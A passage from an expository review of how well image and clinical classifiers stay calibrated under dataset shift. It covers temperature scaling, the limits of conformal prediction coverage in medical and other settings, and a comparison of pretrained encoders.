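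The simplest correction, a single temperature, worked best in their tests on images and nearly removed the 110-layer network's calibration error. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of learned weights, raised that network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. With 100 classes, the matrix has so many weights that it overfits the calibration set.

Those tests used unshifted images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) fitted the temperature on clean photographs and tested the networks on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. ECE stayed low under slight distortion and rose significantly under strong distortion. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks tended to work better than temperature scaling.

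By 2021, overconfidence was no longer common to all modern networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and another design that doesn't use convolution (small filters that slide across the image) were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as the images became more corrupted.

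The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Models pretrained with SimCLR, one of the label-free methods that Park and colleagues used, tended to be worse calibrated than ResNets of the same accuracy pretrained with labels. Many foundation models also learn without labels, so this result is a reason for some caution about them. ECE comparisons also need care, because changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE.

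In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether success in pretraining predicts later reliability. They evaluated large pretrained image and text models on 40 datasets, covering uncertainty, robustness to shift and learning from few examples. On the image tasks, pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.977 with an overall reliability score, so models that fitted the pretraining data better were almost always more reliable. Calibration error was an exception, as was a related measure of how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Larger models and more pretraining data reduced calibration error on average, but a developer cannot infer good calibration from a low pretraining loss.

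### Six classifiers and 97 shifted test sets

The study by Hekler and colleagues has had two subtitles, only one of which mentions foundation models. It covers six complete image classifiers, four of which learned from a larger collection before their final training on ImageNet. ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer are older designs. The newer ones are ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows some ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, which are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of an image.

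Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and three methods that are more flexible on 10% of ImageNet's clean validation images. They tested the models on the remaining 90% and on 97 shifted datasets. Ninety-five of these contain ImageNet images with one of 19 artificial corruptions, such as fog, blur or compression, at one of five levels of severity. The other two contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 images chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

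On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021, making ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two. The newer models had been underconfident, so temperature scaling raised their confidence.

Without recalibration, the older models' ECE rose with the severity of the corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues would have predicted. The newer models also became less accurate, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

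Recalibration on clean images removed this advantage for some models. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three other methods also raised it. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it improved calibration for ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets.

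These comparisons are between each model with and without recalibration. After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECEs than the older ones, even under severe shift. The results are a reason to doubt a correction fitted on clean data, but they don't favour going back to an older model.

### Why a less accurate model can look better calibrated

An invented example shows how ECE can fall while a model gets worse. Suppose a classifier chooses between two diagnoses and gives the same confidence to every image of a given quality, so its ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. On clean images it is 80% confident and right 90% of the time. A developer fits a temperature of 0.63 on these images, which raises the confidence to 90%, and then applies the same temperature to corrupted images.

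| Images (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Original confidence | Original ECE | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Mildly corrupted | 83% | 77% | 0.06 | 87% | 0.04 |
| Severely corrupted | 70% | 72% | 0.02 | 82% | 0.12 |

From clean to severely corrupted images, accuracy drops by 20 points but the original confidence drops by only 8. The ECE still improves, because confidence was 10 points too low on clean images and is only 2 points too high on severely corrupted ones. A low ECE at one level of corruption is therefore partly luck, and here it would rise if the images got worse and accuracy kept falling faster than confidence.

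Recalibrating on clean images corrects the model's underconfidence, which would otherwise have offset some of the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. After recalibration, any drop in accuracy without a matching drop in confidence makes the model overconfident. The severely corrupted images would need a temperature of about 1.11, which lowers confidence slightly, but the temperature of 0.63 fitted to the clean images raises it.

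The same reasoning explains why the older models kept benefiting. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1 on clean images and an even higher one when accuracy falls faster than confidence. The temperature fitted on clean images therefore corrects confidence on corrupted images in the right direction, but not by enough. This also fits Ovadia and colleagues' finding that a temperature fitted on clean data helps under shift but doesn't keep the error from growing.

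A developer can check whether the model is overconfident or underconfident by comparing its average confidence with its accuracy on the calibration set. A fitted temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence, so using a clean calibration set is riskier in that case.

### What changed on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then took ImageNet-trained versions of four of the designs (ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT) and adapted them to four medical datasets. The smallest has 780 breast ultrasound images, and the largest has 109,309 cross-sectional retinal scans. The other two are a set of close-up photographs of skin lesions and a set of children's chest X-rays.

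For each model, they first trained a new final layer with everything else frozen, then trained the whole network, making smaller changes to the early layers. The results don't carry over directly to a linear probe on a frozen medical encoder, because these models were fine-tuned and their pretraining used everyday photographs rather than medical images.

On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers did best on photographs. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it picks up local patterns at several scales, and diagnosis often depends on small differences in texture. This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. The models also differ in the amount of training data and the training method, and the study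 did not separate the effects of these factors from those of architecture.

Recalibration also helped less on three of the medical datasets, though it helped about as much on skin lesions as on photographs. The more flexible methods had beaten temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most dependable on medical images. One likely reason is the amount of data. Hekler and colleagues fitted the corrections on each dataset's validation images, and a dataset of 780 images leaves few for validation. The small number of images also makes the ECEs for breast ultrasound noisy.

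To simulate shifted data, Hekler and colleagues applied 15 artificial corruptions at five severities to the skin images. Some were general, such as blur and noise, and others imitated problems in the clinic, such as black corners or characters on the picture. ECE rose with classification error in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The pattern from ImageNet, where newer models became less accurate but better calibrated, did not appear on the skin images. The researchers conclude that this pattern came from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from network design.

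If so, a developer cannot rely on a modern architecture to stay calibrated when a clinic's images change. Hekler and colleagues do recommend ConvNeXt, because it had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the corrupted skin images. But the evidence on changed images comes from one medical dataset with artificial changes, and a real change of clinic also brings different patients and rates of disease.

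Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied such real changes. Four of their eight tasks are medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from two collections, retinal photographs from several places, and tissue slides with different staining. They compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, including DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images and text. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated on shifted data whichever correction they received. A further comparison indicated that the gain came from pretraining, not from the foundation models' larger size.

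This is consistent with the finding that pretraining on 300 million images gave no better calibration than pretraining on 1.3 million, because Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared foundation models with models that had no pretraining. The latter comparison also suggests that the disappointing medical results of Hekler and colleagues are not a reason to train from scratch. Even the fine-tuned classifiers needed recalibration, and the choice of calibration data significantly affected how well it worked.

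### A robot calibrated on varied scenes

Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, calibrated a robotics model on data that already contained some variation. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. In simulation, the robot had to fetch an object from a drawer or sort objects on a cluttered table.

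A supervising program estimated the risk of failure at each step. Below 20%, the robot carried on. Between 20% and 50%, it paused and took another look, and at 50% or more a conventional motion planner took over. These thresholds make sense only if the estimated risks are roughly right, as with a medical rule to investigate above a certain probability.

To calibrate the risk, Ghaleb and colleagues ran 200 episodes with moderate changes in the scene, and recorded which succeeded. The best temperatures were about 2.5 for the drawer and 2.2 for sorting, so the model had been far too confident. They then tested it on stronger changes, including combinations. Overall, ECE fell from 0.303 to 0.100, but the result depended heavily on the condition:

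| Condition | ECE before calibration | ECE after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Lighting | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Texture | 0.349 | 0.175 |
| Hidden objects and clutter | 0.320 | 0.098 |
| Camera faults | 0.338 | 0.066 |
| Combined | 0.317 | 0.109 |

Calibration made the confidence estimates less accurate only in the unshifted scenes. The robot succeeded every time in those scenes, so near-total confidence was correct and any reduction would add error. At a temperature of 2.5, for example, a predicted success rate of 99.9% becomes 94%. This added error is modest compared with the improvement elsewhere, at least if the robot often meets shifted scenes. If it almost never does, the original confidence estimates are more accurate overall.

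No single temperature suited both the unshifted scenes and those with changed lighting. Under changed lighting, the ECE remained at 0.290 after calibration, nearly six times the unshifted figure, even though calibration had already lowered confidence more than the unshifted scenes required. A temperature high enough for changed lighting would have further increased the error in unshifted scenes.

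The improvement may not be due to temperature alone. In failed episodes under shift, the risk implied by the model's raw confidence averaged 29%, and the calibrated risk averaged 65%. A temperature of 2.5 pulls every probability towards 50%, so it could hardly have raised the average from 29% to 65% by itself. The supervisor appears to use another step to convert confidence into risk, and the comparison may partly measure the effect of that step.

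A smaller comparison in the same study gave the opposite result, with an ECE of 0.158 without calibration and 0.269 with it. Ghaleb and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor, whose interventions change which situations the robot encounters, so the two figures come from different mixes of cases. A medical tool could have the same problem if its predictions influence which patients receive further tests.

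The robot completed 89.5% of the shifted tasks with a cruder supervisor that used an uncalibrated threshold, compared with 77.2% with the calibrated supervisor and 57.5% with none. The cruder supervisor achieved this by intervening almost twice as often, 21.6 times per episode instead of 11.5. Ghaleb and colleagues ran these tests in simulation and make no claim about physical robots.

### How much the calibration data explain

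Hekler and colleagues calibrated on clean images, and their correction worked on clean images but sometimes did harm under severe shift. The correction that Ghaleb and colleagues fitted to varied scenes worked under shift but did slight harm without it. Both results are expected with a single temperature, because it fits the average of the calibration data and is wrong for cases that need a different temperature.

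In the invented example, suppose the developer calibrates on equal numbers of clean and severely corrupted images. The best temperature is then about 0.79. Confidence is 85% on the clean images, 5 points too low, and 77% on the corrupted ones, 7 points too high. Calibrating on clean images alone gave errors of 0 and 12 points. The mixed set reduces the larger error but introduces one on clean images, and no single temperature removes both.

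The two studies differ in more than their calibration data. EVA was underconfident on clean images, while the robot's model was very overconfident under shift. The approach of Hekler and colleagues would not have worked for the robot, which succeeded in every unshifted episode. The fitted temperature would have gone to zero, the problem that Mattei and Loureiro identified, so calibrating the robot's model required varied data.

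Experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the calibration data give cleaner evidence. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) reports that replacing the usual validation images with artificially altered ones substantially improved calibration under shift. With some of the correction methods, calibration on unaltered images remained competitive. However, this works only as far as the alterations resemble the changes that later occur, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out. Blurring a chest X-ray, for example, does not imitate the effect of a new patient population.

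Roschewitz and colleagues found that the added images need not resemble those in the task. They mixed photographs of textures into the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and used the same photographs for mammograms, tissue slides and satellite pictures. This improved calibration under real shifts across all eight datasets. Plain temperature scaling with the texture photographs did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Presumably, the photographs raise the fitted temperature because they have no right answer for the model to be confident about. As with the robot, adding them often worsened calibration on familiar data.

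Methods applied during training show the same trade-off. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises predictions that concentrate on one class. Among uncorrected models trained from scratch, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight tasks. On several datasets, though, models that were better calibrated under shift were worse calibrated on familiar images. These methods seem to give models the kind of margin that the newer models had on ImageNet.

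Averaging several models partly solves this problem, because it lowers confidence most on the cases where the models disagree. In the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, three-model averages were better calibrated than single models on both shifted and familiar data. Correcting each model before averaging worked best on shifted data, while correcting the average worked better on familiar data. When models were averaged, adding texture photographs to the calibration set often worsened calibration, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

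A more direct approach is to give each case its own temperature. Density-Aware Calibration sets it using the distance between an image's representation and those of its nearest neighbours, so that unfamiliar images receive less confidence. In principle, this solves the problem in the worked example, where clean and corrupted images need different temperatures. But distance in a representation is no more dependable for this purpose than it was as a measure of reliability. Roschewitz and colleagues found substantial gains on mammograms, almost no effect on chest X-rays, and worse calibration on tissue slides with some correction methods.

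Settling for too little confidence whenever the data might change is also unsafe. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where cautious predictions are often preferable, but what counts as cautious is less clear for a rare disease. If a model correctly gives a patient a 2% risk of cancer, it is 98% confident that there is none. A temperature of 2 reduces that confidence to 87.5% and so raises the stated risk of cancer to 12.5%. If the rule is to biopsy above 10%, a correction meant to make the model more cautious would lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

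## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate, and what breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", and guarantees that for new patients the set will miss the correct diagnosis no more often than a rate the user chooses in advance. Temperature scaling can bring a model's probabilities into line with past data, but it offers no such guarantee. Conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), but hospital data often fail to meet even those.

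### From scores to prediction sets

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, starts from a finished model, which could be a linear probe on a frozen encoder. It also needs a calibration set, which consists of $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's prediction badly. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
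2. Compute the score of the correct answer for every calibration case.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. If the head gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30% and cancer 15%, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 92%, the set is pneumonia alone. If it spreads its probability over so many diagnoses that none reaches 25%, the set is empty.

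A popular alternative score, called adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities from the most probable diagnosis down to and including the one being scored. In the example with three diagnoses, the scores would be 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00.

Coverage is the share of cases where the prediction set contains the correct answer. A poor model can reach 90% coverage, but only by listing many diagnoses. A better encoder should therefore produce smaller sets at the same coverage.

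### Why the guarantee holds, and over what average

For a new patient with input $X$ and correct answer $Y$, the prediction set $C(X)$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable. In the example, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. If there are no ties, it is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%.

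That probability is an average over calibration sets as well as patients, but a hospital usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for everyone. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how much this matters by classifying images of colon tissue into nine types, with a coverage target of 90%. With ten calibration cases, 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage, and with 200 cases, none did.

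The 19% is close to what the theory predicts. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% when all ten come from the 85% of cases with the lowest scores, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%.

For any $n$, if there are no ties and the population stays the same, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,(n+1-r)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

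where $r$ is the position of the threshold. In the example with 99 cases it is 3 percentage points, so coverage of 87% would be unremarkable. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, calculate that it drops to about 1 point with 1,000 cases.

### How a rare class loses out

Even with a very large calibration set, 90% coverage overall doesn't mean 90% for each kind of patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each possible input when the data may follow any continuous distribution. (Sets that list every answer would do it, but they are useless.)

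Coverage can also differ between diagnoses. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of benign lesions but only 45% of cancers. If 10% of patients have cancer, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This satisfies a 90% guarantee, but 55% of cancer patients receive a set that leaves out cancer.

Now suppose a referral clinic uses the same model and threshold, but 30% of its patients have cancer. Coverage there is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, so the error rate has doubled to 20%, even though the lesions look the same as before. In a screening programme where 2% have cancer, coverage would be 94%, but the sets would still omit most cancers.

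If the clinic knows its own cancer rate, it can reweight the calibration cases. Each cancer case would count three times (30% divided by 10%) and each benign case 0.78 times (70% divided by 90%). This restores overall coverage to 90% but doesn't guarantee 90% for cancers. Using a separate threshold for each diagnosis does guarantee it, as long as the clinic's cases of each diagnosis look the same as those in the calibration set. But the hospital needs enough labelled examples of each diagnosis. With fewer than nine cancers and a 10% error rate, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and every patient's set includes cancer.

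### Skin lesions, tissue slides and a change of clinic

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker showed these failures on medical images in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025, first published at a workshop in 2023). They trained ordinary ResNet-34 classifiers, without a medical foundation model, and used APS to form the sets. One dataset, HAM10K, has photographs of seven skin conditions. The other, CAMELYON17, has 50 tissue slides from five clinics. They cut the slides into small patches and classified each patch as tumour or not. They calibrated on 500 skin images and 1,000 patches, and repeated the calibration ten times for each of five networks.

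On data similar to the training data, overall coverage matched the target in both datasets. On the skin images, though, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles (nevi) and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma. On the slides, coverage missed the target when Mehrtens and colleagues trained on three clinics and tested on the other two, and also when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of tumour patches. They report coverage as curves without numbers, so the size of these shortfalls is hard to judge.

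Recalibrating with 1,000 patches from the two new clinics brought coverage back to the target. Coverage may be somewhat lower for new patients, because the calibration and test patches came from the same pool of images, and patches from a single slide resemble one another.

Mehrtens and colleagues also question how useful the sets are when there are only two possible answers. Suppose 80% of patients receive the correct answer alone, 10% the wrong answer alone, and 10% both. Coverage is 90%, but it is also 90% if 10% receive the wrong answer alone and everyone else receives both, and doctors would learn almost nothing from those sets. When they merged the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage levels contained both.

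Coverage can fall far below its target on patient data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease against a 90% target and found that coverage fell from 97% on the original data to 22% on a new population. The logistic regression model still gave every new patient a single answer, which a doctor could take as a sign of certainty, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

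The size of the shortfall can depend on how the model represents its input. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) used gene activity to predict deaths from sepsis, holding out each of four patient groups in turn for testing. Logistic regression on pathways, which are groups of related genes, averaged 91% coverage against a target of 90%. Models that used individual genes fell substantially short, although they ranked patients about as well. Calibrating with labels from the held-out group brought every model's coverage close to 90%.

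### Using the same cases to train and calibrate

*Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, 2024) found that foundation models, especially Vision Transformers, suit conformal prediction well on standard image benchmarks, and that APS kept its coverage in several difficult settings. But a hospital with few labelled cases may train a head on them and then calibrate on the same cases, which breaks exchangeability even if the patient population does not change. Because the head was fitted to the calibration labels, the scores on those cases are too low. This makes the threshold too low and the prediction sets for new patients too small.

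Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, measured this on nine tasks with three medical encoders (for tissue, retinal photographs and chest X-rays). These encoders can classify an image without further training by matching it to written descriptions. Training a classification head on 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy by 16.9 percentage points on average, but calibrating on the same images reduced coverage to below the target.

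Their solution, based on an older method called full conformal prediction, tries every possible answer for the new patient. To test "pneumonia", it gives the patient's representation that label, adds it to the labelled cases, trains a head on all of them, and computes a score for each. It keeps "pneumonia" in the set unless the patient's score is unusually high compared with the others. When the tested answer is correct, the new case has been treated the same way as the labelled ones, so exchangeability holds. On average, this kept coverage close to the target, with sets about 27% smaller than those from the encoder without a trained head.

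The drawback is that every patient needs a new head for each possible diagnosis. On a 16-class skin task, ordinary training would take at least 2.8 seconds per image. A formula that approximates the best head reduced this to 30 milliseconds. *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) instead proposes adapting the model to the calibration and test images together, without using labels.

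Neither approach accounts for a change in the patient population. In the nine tasks, even standard conformal prediction without a trained head often missed its exact target. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues attribute this partly to chance, partly to differences between the test patients and the labelled ones, and partly to the use of a labelled set with equal numbers of every class, which rarely occurs in practice.

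### Missing measurements at 82 hospitals

Hospital records also differ in which tests doctors ordered. In a study by You and colleagues, logistic regression, a tree-based method called XGBoost and a small neural network predicted deaths in hospital from the first day of intensive care. The study used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals in the American eICU collection and 58,879 patients from six care units of one hospital in MIMIC-IV. All three models used the records directly, without pretrained representations, so the study is evidence about conformal thresholds at new hospitals but not about foundation models.

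The method selects the measurement whose availability varies most between hospitals (in eICU, urine output or the highest bicarbonate level). It then sets one threshold for patients who have that measurement and another for patients who don't. If calibration and new patients are exchangeable within each group, both groups are guaranteed 90% coverage on average. Patients at a new hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration patients in their group, and separate thresholds don't correct for that.

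You et al. measured how far coverage was from 90% in whichever group was worse. Separate thresholds reduced this gap by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points compared with a single threshold, for all three predictors in both collections. When eICU hospitals were analyzed one at a time, the improvement shrank to 0.45 points for logistic regression and almost nothing for the neural network. For XGBoost, the gap grew by 0.23 points, though this could be chance.

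One reason is that coverage errors at different hospitals can cancel when the patients are pooled, as calibration errors can. In an example from You and colleagues, one hospital has 80% coverage for patients with a measurement and 100% for those without it, and another hospital has the reverse. With equal numbers of patients, each group has exactly 90% coverage overall, but its coverage at each hospital is ten points too high or too low. Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, which explains the XGBoost result.

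The coverage gap for patients who died was much larger than any of these. With XGBoost and separate thresholds, overall coverage in eICU was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so overall coverage could stay high despite these misses.

The coverage of deaths also depended on the scale of the predicted probabilities. Multiplying every patient's odds of death by 4 and recalibrating raised it to 59.3%, while dividing the odds by 4 lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the ranking of patients didn't change. Higher odds of death lower the scores of patients who die and raise the scores of those who survive, so the same threshold rule misses different people. Temperature scaling didn't change the sets, because with two classes it preserves the order of the scores.

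Setting thresholds by both predicted risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%. But 63.7% of patients then received a set containing both survival and death, which doesn't help a doctor predict the outcome.

### Weighting calibration cases by similarity

Separate thresholds require someone to know which groups matter. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address the case in which the mix of subgroups changes and nobody has recorded who belongs to which. Earlier weighted methods count each calibration case according to how much more common such cases are in the new population. This requires knowledge of the new population, or a sample from it. Wang and colleagues instead use similarity in representation space and compute a new threshold for each case:

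1. Compute the representations of the new case and all calibration cases.
2. Keep only a fraction $\beta$ of the calibration cases, those most similar to the new one.
3. Give each of the $n'$ remaining cases, and the new case itself, a weight that increases with its similarity $\gamma_i$ to the new case:

$$m_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma_i/\sigma)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n'+1} \exp(\gamma_j/\sigma)}$$

4. Treat the new case's unknown score as infinite, and choose the lowest threshold for which the cases at or below it carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight.
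5. Output every answer whose score is at or below that threshold.

A small $\sigma$ concentrates the weight on the closest cases, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal. If the new image belongs to a difficult subgroup, its neighbours should have high scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the set.

The method assumes that similar representations come from the same or similar subgroups, and that the new population is a different mixture of subgroups already in the calibration set. If an encoder places slides from the same hospital close together, the method could select calibration slides from the hospital that a new slide came from, but only if the calibration set includes some. Subgroups that the representation doesn't separate, such as patients with very small lesions, would benefit little.

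Wang and colleagues do not prove that this version reaches its target coverage. Their theorems apply to two other versions, which use a classifier trained to recognise known subgroups. With a 90% target, one of these averaged 91.0% coverage across 100 different mixtures of subgroups, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Standard conformal prediction averaged 90.5%, but its standard deviation was 2.6 points, so its coverage was more often well above or below the target.

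Wang and colleagues tested the similarity version on ImageNet, divided into 26 subgroups of three classes each. It reached the target of 95% coverage for most of the 100 mixtures, while standard conformal prediction fell short for a significant number. Its coverage varied less than the standard method's but more than that of the versions with a subgroup classifier. They report these results in graphs rather than a table, and did not test the method on medical images.

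A small calibration set would be a problem. In the ImageNet test, $\beta$ was 0.1, which kept about 195 of some 1,950 calibration images. With 99 calibration cases, it would keep ten. Even if all ten matched the new patient exactly, the patient would carry one eleventh of the total weight, or 9%. The ten will normally be less similar, so the patient's share can easily exceed 10%. If the target error rate is 10%, the threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every diagnosis. A larger $\beta$ avoids this but brings in less similar cases.

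Choosing $\sigma$ is also difficult. In a broader comparison, Wang and colleagues optimised it separately for each target, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between getting average coverage right and keeping coverage stable across mixtures. A hospital with no labels for its new patients couldn't measure average coverage or its stability.

### Shift alarms and adaptive sets in a supply chain

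A hospital could also monitor its data for changes and step in when an alarm goes off. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested whether such alarms can tell serious failures from harmless changes. The data were supply-chain business records, not medical data. Lee trained tree-based models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, when COVID-19 was first spreading, and tested them on later records. The eight tasks were to predict details of an order, such as its payment terms. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, and the figures are averages over 50 training runs.

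| What the model predicts | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
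| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Lee applied three standard shift detectors, one of which trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, including the sales office task, where coverage hardly changed. The size of the detected shift had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. For one detector, the population stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift. The usual cut-off is 0.1, so it is less surprising that this detector found a shift on every task. The weak correlation matters more because it doesn't depend on the cut-off, but eight tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

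In the three tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage, the models became more confident after the shift, and the prediction sets shrank as the models became less accurate. The failures were worst where a model relied heavily on a single input whose values had changed, such as an order's identification number. Across 16 tasks, including eight from outside the supply chain, the top input's share of importance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. This measure worked for gradient-boosted trees but poorly for neural networks, so it probably wouldn't help with a head that uses hundreds of numbers from an encoder.

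Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which changes the error rate used to set the threshold as correct answers come in. With $\alpha_t$ as the current setting, $\alpha$ as the target and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and a target error rate of 10%, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten is a miss.

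In the three worst tasks, this recovered 47.5 points of coverage for shipping condition, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for sales group, but it made the sets much larger. For shipping condition, the only one of the three where Lee considered the result usable, the sets contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers, or roughly 14. For sales group, they contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, or at least 340.

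The rule also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A business learns an order's payment terms quickly, but a biopsy result may take weeks, and patients sent home without a biopsy may never get a definite diagnosis. In a hospital, the sets would therefore adapt late, and mostly to patients whose doctors already suspected disease strongly enough to order a biopsy.

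## Eight encoders compared on retinal, tissue and chest X-ray images

A hospital that wants trustworthy probabilities can change the encoder as well as the calibration correction. In a study first presented at a 2025 workshop, Huang and Razavian tested how much the encoder matters. They trained linear probes on frozen encoders for nine diagnostic tasks and measured calibration and the size of conformal prediction sets.

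### The encoders and the tasks

Huang and Razavian count seven encoders but describe eight:

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Pretraining method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | Everyday photographs in about 21,000 categories | Predicting the category labels |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images from the internet | Student and teacher networks, no labels |
| BioMedCLIP | 15 million images with text from scientific articles | Matching images to their text |
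| RETFound | 1.6 million retinal images | Without labels, in two versions |
| CTransPath | 15 million public tissue patches | Contrastive learning, no labels |
| UNI | 100 million tissue images from two Boston hospitals | Student and teacher networks, no labels |
| MRM | Chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR | Filling in hidden parts of both |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays from several public collections | DINOv2's method |

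The results cover nine encoders because they include two versions of RETFound, one trained to fill in hidden patches (MAE) and one trained with DINOv2's method. The comparison used ImageNet-21k, DINOv2 and BioMedCLIP on all nine tasks, and the specialised encoders only on tasks with their own kind of image.

Huang and Razavian say every encoder is a ViT-Large, so only the pretraining differs. But the published RAD-DINO has 87 million parameters, while a ViT-Large has about 300 million, so the encoders may differ in size too.

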